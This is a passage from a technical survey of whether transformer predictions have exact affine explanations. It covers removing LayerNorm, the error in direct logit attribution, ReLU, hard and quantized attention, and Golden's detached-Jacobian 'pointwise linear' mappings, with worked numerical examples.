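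The last normalisation layer is the hardest to remove because it stops training from lowering the loss just by making the final vector longer. By the zero-product result, the gradient of the loss has no component along that vector while the layer is present. Without the layer, scaling up all the scores reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest score, so the vectors keep growing. Kanavalau and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that pulls the vectors' size towards a fixed target.

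An exact description loses little if the last normalisation layer is kept. With RMSNorm and no bias in the output layer, this normalisation divides the scores of all tokens by the same positive number. That changes the model's confidence but not its ranking of the tokens. If everything before the normalisation were piecewise affine, the ranking would still have an exact piecewise-linear explanation.

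### From 49% error to zero

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to that vector. The final normalisation and a matrix then turn the vector into scores, or logits, for the possible next tokens. Because the vector is a sum, direct logit attribution can measure each component's contribution separately, by dividing the component's output by the normalisation scale recorded during the run and multiplying the result by the matrix. This is meant to estimate the component's direct effect, which is the change in the logits when its output is subtracted from the final vector and the scale is recomputed.

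Direct logit attribution and a component's direct effect can differ a good deal. Suppose the final vector (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (0, 4) from another, and a logit equals the second entry after RMSNorm. Direct logit attribution gives the first component a contribution of zero, because its second entry is zero. But removing that component lowers the scale to 2.83 and raises the logit from 1.13 to 1.41, so its direct effect is −0.28.

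Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, and 58% in the control model. In the model without LayerNorm, it was exactly zero. The zero follows from algebra, because removing a term from an affine function changes the output by exactly that term's share. The 49% is more informative, because it measures how wrong researchers can be when they treat the final scale as a constant in an ordinary model.

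Removing LayerNorm did not, however, make attribution patching more accurate on 480 prompts about who gave what to whom. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces an internal vector with the one from a slightly different prompt, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching requires a separate run for each replacement, while attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying gradients by differences between vectors. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm was a major source of error in these estimates because it makes the gradient vanish along the vector itself. The remaining error presumably comes from GPT-2's other nonlinear parts, GELU and attention, which removing LayerNorm leaves in place.

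The models without LayerNorm also work differently from the originals. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons", which affect all logits about equally and so change the probabilities mainly through LayerNorm. They enlarge the final vector, which makes LayerNorm shrink the differences between the logits. After LayerNorm was removed, fixing these neurons at their average values had no effect on the loss, and the model was more confident and less well calibrated. An exact attribution for the model without LayerNorm can therefore be wrong about the original, especially about its confidence.

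Other researchers freeze the scales only while they switch off parts of an unmodified model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads are off. Switching off heads also changes the scale, which might have made some heads look like backups. With frozen scales, the known backups kept 81% of their extra activity, and the method identified them more reliably than before. But the effect of freezing is hard to predict. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) deletes four coordinates from the inputs to certain attention layers. Freezing the scale raised average accuracy after this deletion from 4.5% to 15.2% in a model with 340 million parameters, but lowered it from 28.9% to 22.3% in one with 1.3 billion.

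### Larger models and other replacements

The largest model from which these experiments removed LayerNorm has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models. Baroni and colleagues are optimistic about scaling up because the training data needed for removal grew more slowly than model size. But the larger models needed extensive tuning, and training sometimes failed completely. Kanavalau and colleagues also trained models from scratch while phasing out normalisation, which raised loss by 0.7–1.8%, but only up to 30 million parameters and on simple children's stories. They leave open whether and how a fixed scale would work with the extreme activations found in large models.

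Normalisation can depend on the input and still be piecewise affine. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes BandNorm, which splits a centred vector into its positive and negative parts and limits the total size of each with a piecewise-affine projection. It avoids division, but training a GPT-2-sized model with it raised the loss by 0.184. In a similar model with piecewise-affine activation functions, removing all 25 LayerNorms after training and folding their replacements into the weights raised the loss by only 0.0087. Another substitute, from *Transformers without Normalization*, applies a tanh curve to each entry. This removes the shared scale but leaves a smooth nonlinearity, so there are still no linear regions.

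### Preprocessing: exact in which features?

The same distinction applies to preprocessing. Many systems standardise each feature with a mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ taken from the training set. If the first layer computes $W(x-m)/s + b$, it is equivalent to a layer with weights $W\,\text{diag}(1/s)$ and bias $b - W(m/s)$ applied to the raw features. Any other fixed affine step, such as converting a picture to greyscale with fixed colour weights, can also be merged into the first layer.

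Rewriting the affine description in terms of raw inputs changes the units of the weights. Suppose a model gives standardised height a weight of 2, and heights in the training set have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The raw weight is 0.2 per centimetre. The contributions change as well, because an input of zero now means a height of 0 cm instead of the average height.

Preprocessing that scales each example by its own values can't be folded into the first layer's weights. Audio pipelines commonly divide each recording by its loudest sample, and some image pipelines divide each picture by its own standard deviation. Multiplying the raw input by a positive constant then doesn't change the output, so the dot product of the gradient and the raw input is zero, as with RMSNorm.

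A log spectrogram causes a different problem. It divides a recording into short time windows and gives the logarithm of the power at each frequency. Each power is $P_k = a_k^2 + b_k^2$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed weighted sums of the sound samples, so both the squares and the logarithm break the affine description. Suppose a ReLU network takes the features $\log P_k$ as input and gives them the weights $w_k$ within some region. Doubling the recording's amplitude multiplies every $P_k$ by 4, which adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to each feature. As long as the features stay in the region, each doubling changes the output by $1.39\sum_k w_k$, whereas an affine function of the raw samples would change twice as much on the second doubling as on the first.

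The explanation is still exact for the spectrogram, and "more energy at this pitch raises the score" is probably more useful than a weight for each of 16,000 samples per second. But it can't be translated into exact weights on the samples. Multiplying each sample by its gradient doesn't solve this. Because $\log P_k(\alpha x) = \log P_k(x) + 2\log\alpha$, the products add up to $2\sum_k w_k$ for every recording in the region.

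Some preprocessing steps preserve the affine description but make it uninformative. If a system converts age into ten-year bands, the model's output does not change with age within a band. The exact weight on raw age is therefore zero for almost everyone, even if moving from 39 to 40 changes the decision.

### Tokens are isolated points

Language models receive text as tokens from a fixed list and look up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and gives each an embedding with 768 entries, so before the model adds information about position, text can produce only one point per token in a 768-dimensional space. Even if everything after the lookup were piecewise affine, almost every point in a linear region would correspond to no text.

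This makes the weights less meaningful. Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens with the one-number embeddings 0, 1 and 3. The networks $\text{ReLU}(x - 2)$ and $5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2.8)$ both output 0, 0 and 1 on these tokens, so they give the same outputs for every text. At the third token, the first network's exact map is $x - 2$ and the second's is $5x - 14$. Their weights, 1 and 5, describe the response to a tiny change in the embedding, but no edit to the text can make such a change.

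Users can swap one token for another. If both versions of the text lie in the same region, the exact change in output is the region's weights times the difference between the embeddings. The distance to the region's border doesn't reliably show which swaps stay inside, because the nearest token in one direction may be far beyond the border while the nearest in another is still within it. The reliable test is to run the model on the new text and compare its activation pattern with the original's.

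With a finite set of inputs, another way to get an exact result is to check every text on a list. Somani did this for a small part of the GPT-2-sized model without LayerNorm that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. After replacing an attention head with a short program and recalibrating it, Somani used exact arithmetic to verify the choice on all 1,280 prompts in about a minute. The guarantee covers only those prompts, and the checking software found an input outside the list on which it fails. Somani also proved that the choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01. This second result covers a full-dimensional set of vectors, although few if any of them come from real text.

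## What does attention do to the affine description?

Attention, which lets a transformer move information between tokens, breaks the affine description in two ways. It multiplies functions of the input by one another, and it passes some of the products through softmax, which is smooth rather than piecewise linear. Replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function fixes only the second problem, because the products remain.

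### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To update token $i$, the head scores every token $j$ by the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, usually divided by a constant. Softmax turns these scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

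$$o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}} .$$

Most language models also apply a mask, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Several heads run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs.

If the weights $p_{ij}$ were constants, the output would be a linear function of the tokens, but the weights depend on the input. Each score $x_i^{\mathsf T} W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K x_j$ is quadratic in the input. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, and the resulting weights multiply the values, which also depend on the input.

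The one exception is a text with a single token, because the softmax of one score is always 1 and the head therefore outputs $W_V x_1$. Ma and Wolfinger start their analysis of a language model's inner layers with single-token inputs, then add the interactions between tokens.

### A head with two tokens

With two tokens, the weight on the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2),$$

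so the output is $v_2 + \sigma(s_1-s_2)\,(v_1 - v_2)$. The sigmoid acts as a gate between the two values, much like the gates of an LSTM.

Suppose that each token is a single number, all three matrices equal 1, and the head is updating the second token. The output is then

$$o = x_2 + \sigma\big(x_2(x_1-x_2)\big)\,(x_1-x_2).$$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first token gets a weight of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and the output is about 2.76. But a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by 1.09 times that increase, not 0.88 times, because it also increases the weight on $x_1$.

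With $x_2$ fixed at 1 and $z = x_1 - 1$, the output is $1 + z\,\sigma(z)$, a SiLU unit plus a constant. Softmax attention is also analytic, so by the argument for smooth activation functions, it has no linear regions unless it is affine everywhere.

### ReLU attention is piecewise cubic

The obvious fix is to use ReLU in place of softmax. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024), in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline*, show that this makes attention piecewise polynomial, with degree 3 instead of 1. We can find the degree by counting factors of the input in

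$$o_i = \sum_j \text{ReLU}(q_i \cdot k_j)\,v_j .$$

The query and the key are each affine in the input, so the score, which is their product, is quadratic. ReLU either keeps the score or replaces it with zero, and multiplying by the value makes the result cubic. The borders between pieces lie where a score is zero, so they are quadratic surfaces.

In the two-number example, the output is $x_1^2x_2 + x_2^3$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and $x_2^3$ otherwise. It is 10 at (3, 1) and 80 at (6, 2), so doubling both inputs multiplies the output by eight.

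Composing layers multiplies their degrees. A ReLU feed-forward layer has degree 1, so it leaves the degree unchanged, but each attention layer can triple it. After $t$ layers the degree can be as high as $3^t$, which is 531,441 for 12 layers. Residual connections don't change this bound. Lai and colleagues leave out layer normalisation because it doesn't fit a polynomial description.

The cubic terms disappear if only the query varies. When the keys and values are fixed, the formula above is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose input weights are the keys and whose output weights are the values. It is piecewise affine in the query, with polyhedral regions. The affine description fails when the whole input varies, because these weights come from the other tokens.

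ReLU attention can also multiply two inputs exactly. One head can compute $x_a\,\text{ReLU}(x_b)$ and another $x_a\,\text{ReLU}(-x_b)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $x_a x_b$. Lai and colleagues use this to prove that ReLU transformers can represent any function built from sums, products and maxima. Whether these functions include every continuous piecewise polynomial depends on the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture of 1956.

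The word "smoothed" in Lai and colleagues' title overstates their theorem. The result is exact for ReLU attention, but softmax attention isn't close to ReLU attention. At (3, 1), softmax gives 2.76 and ReLU gives 10, mainly because only the softmax weights sum to 1. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that softmax is a poor smooth substitute for ReLU.

### Hard attention with fixed keys

Hard attention puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. It is the limit of softmax attention as the temperature $\tau$, which divides the scores, goes to zero.

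Suppose again that the keys and values are fixed and only the query $q$ varies. Key $j$ has the highest score when $q \cdot (k_j - k_l) \ge 0$ for every other key $l$. These inequalities are linear in $q$, so the queries for which key $j$ scores highest form a convex polyhedron. The output is the constant $v_j$ throughout the interior of that polyhedron.

Su and Liu point out in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that these polyhedra form a power diagram, which is another name for the Laguerre–Voronoi diagram that Ma and Wolfinger use for output tokens. Here the centres are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths. The squared distance minus weight, which decides the cell that a query falls in, is then

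$$\|q - k_j\|^2 - \|k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j ,$$

which is smallest for the key with the highest score.

The weights give longer keys an advantage, and some keys may never be selected. With one-dimensional keys 1, 2 and 4, every positive query selects key 4 and every negative query selects key 1. Even the query 2, which equals key 2, selects key 4, because the scores are 2, 4 and 8. If all keys have the same length, the weights cancel and each query selects the nearest key.

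The resulting explanation is exact but leaves out the query's role in determining which value the head returns. Inside a cell, the head's output doesn't change with the query, so the query gets a weight of zero. As with the ten-year age bands in the previous section, the query affects the output only when a change in it crosses the border into another cell.

### Hard attention when every token varies

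If the whole input can vary, a hard-attention head outputs $W_V x_j$ for the winning token $j$. This is linear, with weight matrix $W_V$ on that token and zero on all the others. But token $j$ beats token $l$ only if

$$x_i^{\mathsf T} W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K (x_j - x_l) \ge 0 ,$$

which is a quadratic condition on the input. The regions therefore have curved borders in general.

A slight change to the two-number example shows this. If positional information adds 1 to the second token's own score, the first token scores higher when $x_1x_2 > x_2^2 + 1$. For positive $x_2$, this means $x_1 > x_2 + 1/x_2$, so the border is part of a hyperbola. When $x_1 = 3$, the head outputs 3 for $x_2$ between about 0.38 and 2.62, and $x_2$ for other positive values.

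The output can also jump at a border, which never happens in a ReLU network. If $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1$ rises past 2, the output jumps from 1 to 2.

With hard attention, every prediction away from a border again has a weight matrix and a bias that are exact throughout a full-dimensional region. But the region isn't a polyhedron, so linear programs can no longer find its faces or its neighbours. Depth doesn't make the borders more complicated, because all the earlier layers together are affine inside a region, so the next layer's scores are still quadratic in the original input. With ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation, a hard-attention transformer of any depth has only flat and quadratic borders, whereas with ReLU attention the polynomial degree can triple with every layer.

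The borders become flat if the query is constant, because the scores are then linear in the tokens. If a head with a constant query also uses the same numbers as scores and values, it outputs their maximum. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, use attention to compute maxima and prove that hard-attention transformers can reproduce any continuous piecewise-linear function exactly on a bounded set. Reproducing a ReLU network with $D$ layers takes $3D+1$ transformer blocks. Their construction for an arbitrary function uses far more, such as 299,997 blocks for a function of two one-number tokens with ten linear regions.

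Gu and colleagues also bound the error from replacing hard attention with softmax in these networks. If every score is multiplied by $\lambda$, the error for one layer of maxima over $T$ tokens is at most a constant times $T^2/\lambda$. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore brings the softmax network as close as we like to the piecewise-linear function, but doesn't give it any linear regions.

### How many regions can hard attention produce?

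Su and Liu count the regions in a setting where the borders stay flat. One query token varies, the keys and values in every block are fixed, and the temperature is zero. The feed-forward layers use ReLU, and there are no normalisation layers. For $N$ tokens, $H$ heads per block, vectors with $d$ entries and $L$ blocks, the maximum number of regions grows with $N$ as

$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L} .$$

Each head divides the space into at most $N$ cells, one per key. The heads of a block all read the same vector, so their divisions overlap, and each combination of winning keys that occurs defines one region. With $H$ heads, there are at most $N^H$ regions.

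The dimension also limits the number of cells. Multiplying a query by a positive number doesn't change which key scores highest, so every cell is a cone with its tip at the origin. In a plane, a head with ten keys makes at most ten wedges. Overlaying the wedges of two such heads gives at most 20 borders and therefore at most 20 wedges, not 100. In general, cones in $d$ dimensions can be counted by where they meet a sphere around the origin. The sphere's surface has only $d-1$ dimensions, so the exponent stops growing at $d-1$, one less than in the hyperplane count for ReLU layers.

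The feed-forward layer then cuts each cell into a number of pieces that doesn't depend on $N$. Each further block can divide every existing region again, assuming that none of its borders coincides with an entire region of the earlier blocks. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 blocks, so the exponent of $N$ for a hard-attention version would be 144. Doubling the length of the text would multiply the maximum number of regions by about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

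To prove that the exponent is attainable, Su and Liu build a network that works much like the folding constructions for ReLU networks. Each head divides one coordinate into $N$ slices, and the value it returns moves a box inside the chosen slice to a common position. The feed-forward layer stretches the box to fill the original range. The next block then makes all its cuts inside every box at once.

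The stretching factor is $8N$ per block, so with 1,000 tokens and 12 blocks, the slopes reach about $7 \times 10^{46}$. Training is even less likely to find such weights than those of the tent network. The weight matrix is also the same on all the boxes that the proof counts, and only the constant differs. The count is therefore a limit on how finely hard attention can divide the space, and a poor estimate of how many different explanations a trained model has.

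### How close is a deployed model to hard attention?

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so for given queries and keys, the same token gets the largest weight at every temperature. The power diagram therefore shows exactly which token gets the most weight in a real head, but not how much weight it gets.

Su and Liu also bound the difference between softmax and hard attention away from the borders. Suppose that the winning score leads every other score by at least $\delta$. Each other token then has at most $e^{-\delta/\tau}$ times the winner's weight, so together they have at most $(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}$. If $D$ is the largest distance between the winning value and any other value, the output differs from the winning value by at most

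$$D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau} .$$

The head's sensitivity to its query shrinks at the same exponential rate.

Standard attention corresponds to $\tau = 1$, once the usual scaling of the scores is included. The winning token's score must lead by about 11.5 in a text of 1,000 tokens, and by about 16.1 in one of 100,000, for this bound to guarantee that the other tokens have less than 1% of the weight. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 5, the bound on the other tokens' total weight is 6.7, which is useless because the weights sum to 1.

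Hard attention describes softmax attention less accurately as texts get longer. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) notes that the largest softmax weight approaches zero as the number of tokens $N$ grows. If no two scores differ by more than 5, for example, the largest weight is at most 13% with 1,000 tokens and 0.15% with 100,000. The paper proposes multiplying the scores by $s \log N$, where $s$ is a learned number. If the highest score exceeds every other by at least $\delta$, the other tokens' combined weight is then at most about $N^{1 - s\delta}$, which shrinks as $N$ grows if $\delta > 1/s$. Models trained this way did better on long texts, and their attention would also be easier to approximate by hard attention.

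The assumption of fixed keys largely holds when only the last token changes in a language model with a causal mask. The keys and values of all earlier tokens stay the same in every layer, and only the last token's own key and value change. In a hard-attention version of the model, the borders between two earlier tokens would therefore be flat, and only borders involving the last token's own score could curve.

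The region count for hard attention doesn't apply to a softmax model, which has no such regions. With several layers, the two models may also differ in which tokens get the highest attention scores. A softmax head passes on a mixture of values where a hard-attention head would pass on a single value, so the next layer receives different vectors and can rank the tokens differently. Normalisation layers, which Su and Liu leave out, add another nonlinearity.

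### Can a different form of attention restore the affine description?

Several alternatives to softmax still allow an exact description of some kind. The table covers heads in which nothing else, such as a normalisation of the queries and keys, depends on the input.

| Form of attention | Output when only the query varies | Output when every token varies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Smooth | Smooth |
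| ReLU without division | Piecewise affine | Piecewise cubic |
| Linear (the scores are the weights) | Linear | One cubic polynomial |
| Hard | Piecewise constant | Affine within curved borders |
| Softmax with an interpolated exponential | Ratio of affine functions in each region | Ratio of polynomials in each region |
| Softmax with a rounded exponential | Piecewise constant | Affine within curved borders |

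Linear attention has no regions to count, since

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\,v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\mathsf T}\Big)\,q ,$$

which is a matrix built from the tokens times the query. It gives up the affine description for a polynomial one, and the degree still triples with each layer. Riggs's experiments, described earlier, suggest that the cost in performance is modest but uncertain.

*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that ReLU attention approached or matched softmax attention in image models when the attention weights were divided by the number of tokens. If the input length is fixed, that number is constant, so dividing by it leaves the function piecewise cubic. However, these models also normalised their queries and keys, which brings back division by a quantity that depends on the input.

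Results for language are less encouraging. In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025), Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida compared softmax with several alternatives, including three based on ReLU, in a model with 124 million parameters. All performed similarly on texts of the training length, about 1,000 tokens, but softmax degraded less than most on longer texts. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) compared models that fill in missing words and found a lower loss with softmax than with a ReLU-based method that relies on sorting.

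Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons. A token whose score falls below zero gets no gradient, like a ReLU unit that is off. More importantly, their experiments indicate that softmax benefits more from dividing the weights by their sum than from the exponential. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) found that, in models with about 300 million parameters, dividing by a different measure of size matched softmax, while multiplying by a learned gate was slightly worse. Both replacements still depend on the input. The exponential therefore seems easier to replace than the division, which is the part that interferes with an affine description.

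Forcing the weights to sum to 1 also complicates explanation, because a softmax head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on one simple task, a softmax model with low loss must put nearly all of that weight on the first token. A small ReLU model reached similar accuracy with weights near zero on that token. Hard attention has the same problem as softmax because it always selects a token.

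The most promising way to avoid the division comes from work on low-precision hardware. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) replaces the exponential with a few stored values. In one version, the head subtracts the highest score from all the others, gives zero weight to any token that scores more than 6 below it, and rounds the remaining differences to a grid. With four intervals, the grid points are 0, −1.5, −3, −4.5 and −6.

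For example, scores of 5, 4 and 2 are 0, −1 and −3 relative to the highest. These round to 0, −1.5 and −3, which give weights of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039 after division. Exact softmax would give 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The rounded weights stay the same until a difference crosses the midpoint between two grid points. Within a region, their sum before division is therefore constant, and dividing by it keeps the output affine. The output is a fixed weighted sum of the values, and hence affine in the tokens, as with hard attention, but it can combine many tokens.

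Zhu and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, and the final loss was only slightly higher than with exact softmax.

| Version of the exponential | Intervals | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated between grid points | 4 | 0.007 |
| Rounded to grid points | 4 | 0.019 |
| Rounded to grid points | 16 | 0.004 |

An increase of 0.01 raises perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 1%. Each model was trained only once, and Zhu and colleagues don't interpret differences below 0.01, so the ranking of the two smallest figures is weak evidence of a real difference.

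A rounded function is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient, so training has to use the slope of the interpolated version. When Zhu and colleagues let the grid depend on the highest and lowest scores but ignored this dependence in the gradient, the final loss was 0.65 to 3.07 nats higher, even though the output formula was unchanged. They also warn that a model has to use the same version in training and deployment, so rounding can't simply be added to an existing model to explain it.

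Rounding also creates very small regions. If 1,000 scores are spread evenly over bins of width 1.5, the score nearest a bin edge is typically less than 0.001 from it. Crossing that edge substantially changes only one token's share of the attention, so neighbouring explanations in a single head may be similar. But each is exact only over a tiny range. The borders between regions are still curved when every token varies. For the whole model to be exactly affine within each region, the rest of the transformer would also need ReLU feed-forward layers and fixed normalisation scales.

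## What does freezing the nonlinear parts explain?

Freezing turns a transformer into a linear function for one input at a time. A researcher runs the model on a text, records the attention weights, normalisation scales and gate values, and treats them as constants. Only fixed matrices and additions remain, so the output is an exact weighted sum of the input embeddings. The method needs no retraining and leaves the model's output unchanged. But many other weighted sums give the same output, so an exact match is little evidence of how the model would respond to a different text.

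### From image denoisers to language models

In 2019, Mohan and colleagues applied this kind of explanation to ReLU networks built without biases to remove noise from images. Every term in the constant part of a region's affine map contains a bias, so these networks compute $f(x) = Ax$, where $A$ is the Jacobian. Multiplying $A$ by the noisy image gives the cleaned image, and each row of $A$ shows which input pixels the network combined to produce one output pixel.

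In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward or normalisation layers. With the attention weights held constant, such a model is a sum of linear paths from input tokens to the output. This separates the question of what the model does given where it attends from the question of why it attends there.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extended the idea to full-sized language models. Each nonlinear component contains a factor that is linear in its input, and Golden froze the rest.

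| Component | Formula | Frozen | Still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x / r(x)$ | The scale $r(x)$ | $x$ |
| Swish | $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$ | The gate value $\sigma(\beta x)$ | $x$ |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | The gate value $\Phi(x)$ | $x$ |
| SwiGLU | $\text{Swish}(Wx) \odot Zx$ | All of $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j p_{ij}\,W_V x_j$ | The weights $p_{ij}$ | $W_V x_j$ |

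The freezing affects only the gradient. In PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, an operation called "detach" makes automatic differentiation treat a value as a constant. The model runs as usual, and differentiating it then gives the detached Jacobian $J^+$, which has one matrix for each input token. The output vector is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+\,x_i .$$

The formula has no constant term because the models' linear layers have no biases. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole text. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, and computing all of them for an eight-token text takes about ten seconds on one GPU.

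The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way, partly because multiplying a normalisation layer's Jacobian by the layer's input gives almost zero.

### Golden's results

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B, with its weights rounded to four bits. The relative error (the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the outputs) was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The errors shrink as numerical precision increases, so they are rounding errors. The match follows from algebra, so the measurements mainly confirm that the code froze everything required.

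The contents of the matrices are more informative. Golden used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one output direction, and its singular value gives its strength. Golden estimated how many parts matter using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single part accounted for almost all of the sum. Later tokens had higher values, especially in Qwen.

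Many of the strongest directions correspond to recognisable words. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The main output directions matched likely next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions matched prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also some words with no clear connection to the prompt. Golden also computed a detached Jacobian for each layer's output. The directions were unintelligible in early layers, but in Qwen 3 14B clear concepts appeared by layer 25.

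Golden then used the matrices to steer models. Golden took the matrix computed at an intermediate layer for the input "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into the same layer's activations. Given the prompt "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a Grand Canyon trail named after the bridge, and Gemma 3 12B wrote about a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden describes these three trials as pilot results but takes them as evidence that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations.

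### Exact at one input only

Golden acknowledges that the match holds only at the input where the matrices were computed, and that the detached Jacobian can be very different a short distance away. The published version therefore calls the models "pointwise linear" instead of locally linear.

A single Swish unit with $\beta = 1$ shows the difference. At $x = 1$ the gate value is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, which is also the output. The frozen description is the line $0.731x$. The true slope there is

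$$\sigma(1) + \sigma(1)\,(1-\sigma(1)) = 0.928,$$

because increasing $x$ also opens the gate. The tangent line is therefore $0.928x - 0.197$.

| Input | Swish | Frozen line | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | 1.226 | 1.097 | 1.195 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |

Freezing a Swish gate at an input of 1 gives the straight line that joins the origin to the function's value at that input. This line and the tangent are both exact at 1. At 1.5 the frozen line is off by 0.130 and the tangent by 0.031, but at zero only the frozen line is exact. The frozen line therefore gives the effect of removing the input entirely, while the tangent approximates the effect of changing it slightly.

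This advantage doesn't carry over to attention. In the two-token head from the previous section, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the frozen output is $0.88x_1 + 0.12x_2$, or 2.76. If we remove the first token, the frozen weights give 0.12, but the head outputs 1 because all its attention moves to the remaining token. The frozen weights are also wrong for small changes. The true derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 0.33, nearly three times the frozen weight of 0.12, because $x_2$ also sets the query.

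Golden argues that an explanation's validity in a neighbourhood matters less for language models, since texts correspond only to isolated points in the embedding space. This is a fair point about tiny changes to an embedding, but people who want to explain a prediction often want to know what would happen if a word were different. Replacing a word changes the attention weights, scales and gates that the explanation holds constant.

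### Many matrices give the same output

For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, consider the matrix

$$M = \frac{y\,x^{\mathsf T}}{\|x\|^2} .$$

Multiplying the matrix $y\,x^{\mathsf T}/\|x\|^2$ by $x$ gives $y\,(x^{\mathsf T}x)/\|x\|^2 = y$. So this matrix reproduces any model's output exactly at $x$, and we can write it down using only $x$ and the model's output $y$. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $y = 10$, it is the row (1.2, 1.6), whose product with $x$ is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10.

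A text with several tokens works the same way if $x$ lists all their embeddings one after another. With eight tokens, each output value of Llama 3.2 3B is a weighted sum of 24,576 input values. Matching that value imposes only one equation on the weights, so nearly all of them can be chosen freely.

The matrix $M$ is also a useful baseline for Golden's other findings. Its stable rank is exactly 1. Its only output direction is $y$, which decodes to the model's most likely next tokens, and its input direction for each token is the token's own embedding. So even a description with no information about the mechanism would give a nearly rank-one matrix whose main directions match the prediction and the prompt. The weaker directions Golden found are better evidence, because $M$ has none. In the last layers of Qwen 3 14B, for example, some of these decoded to "coast" and "highway".

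The steering trials have a similar problem. If $M$ came from "The Golden Gate", multiplying it by a new prompt would give some multiple of the hidden vector for "The Golden Gate". Adding that vector could plausibly steer the model towards the bridge without the detached Jacobian. Comparing this with steering by the detached Jacobian would show how much the full matrix contributes.

Even if we keep the model's own components, we still have a choice to make wherever the model multiplies two functions of the input. For example, $y = x_1x_2$ equals 6 at (2, 3). The table also shows what each description predicts at (2.1, 3.1), where the true output is 6.51.

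| Treatment | Description | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Prediction at (2.1, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_2$ | $3x_1$ | 6 and 0 | 6.3 |
| Freeze $x_1$ | $2x_2$ | 0 and 6 | 6.2 |
| Average the two | $1.5x_1 + x_2$ | 3 and 3 | 6.25 |
| Tangent | $3x_1 + 2x_2 - 6$ | 6 and 6, with a constant of −6 | 6.5 |

All four are exact at (2, 3), but they assign responsibility to the inputs in completely different ways. We have the same choice of what to freeze in a SwiGLU unit. Golden freezes $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ and lets $Zx$ vary, but freezing $Zx$ and the sigmoid while letting $Wx$ vary reproduces the output equally well. We can choose separately for each unit, so a layer with 1,000 units has up to $2^{1000}$ exact frozen descriptions.

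### Does the model's own structure settle it?

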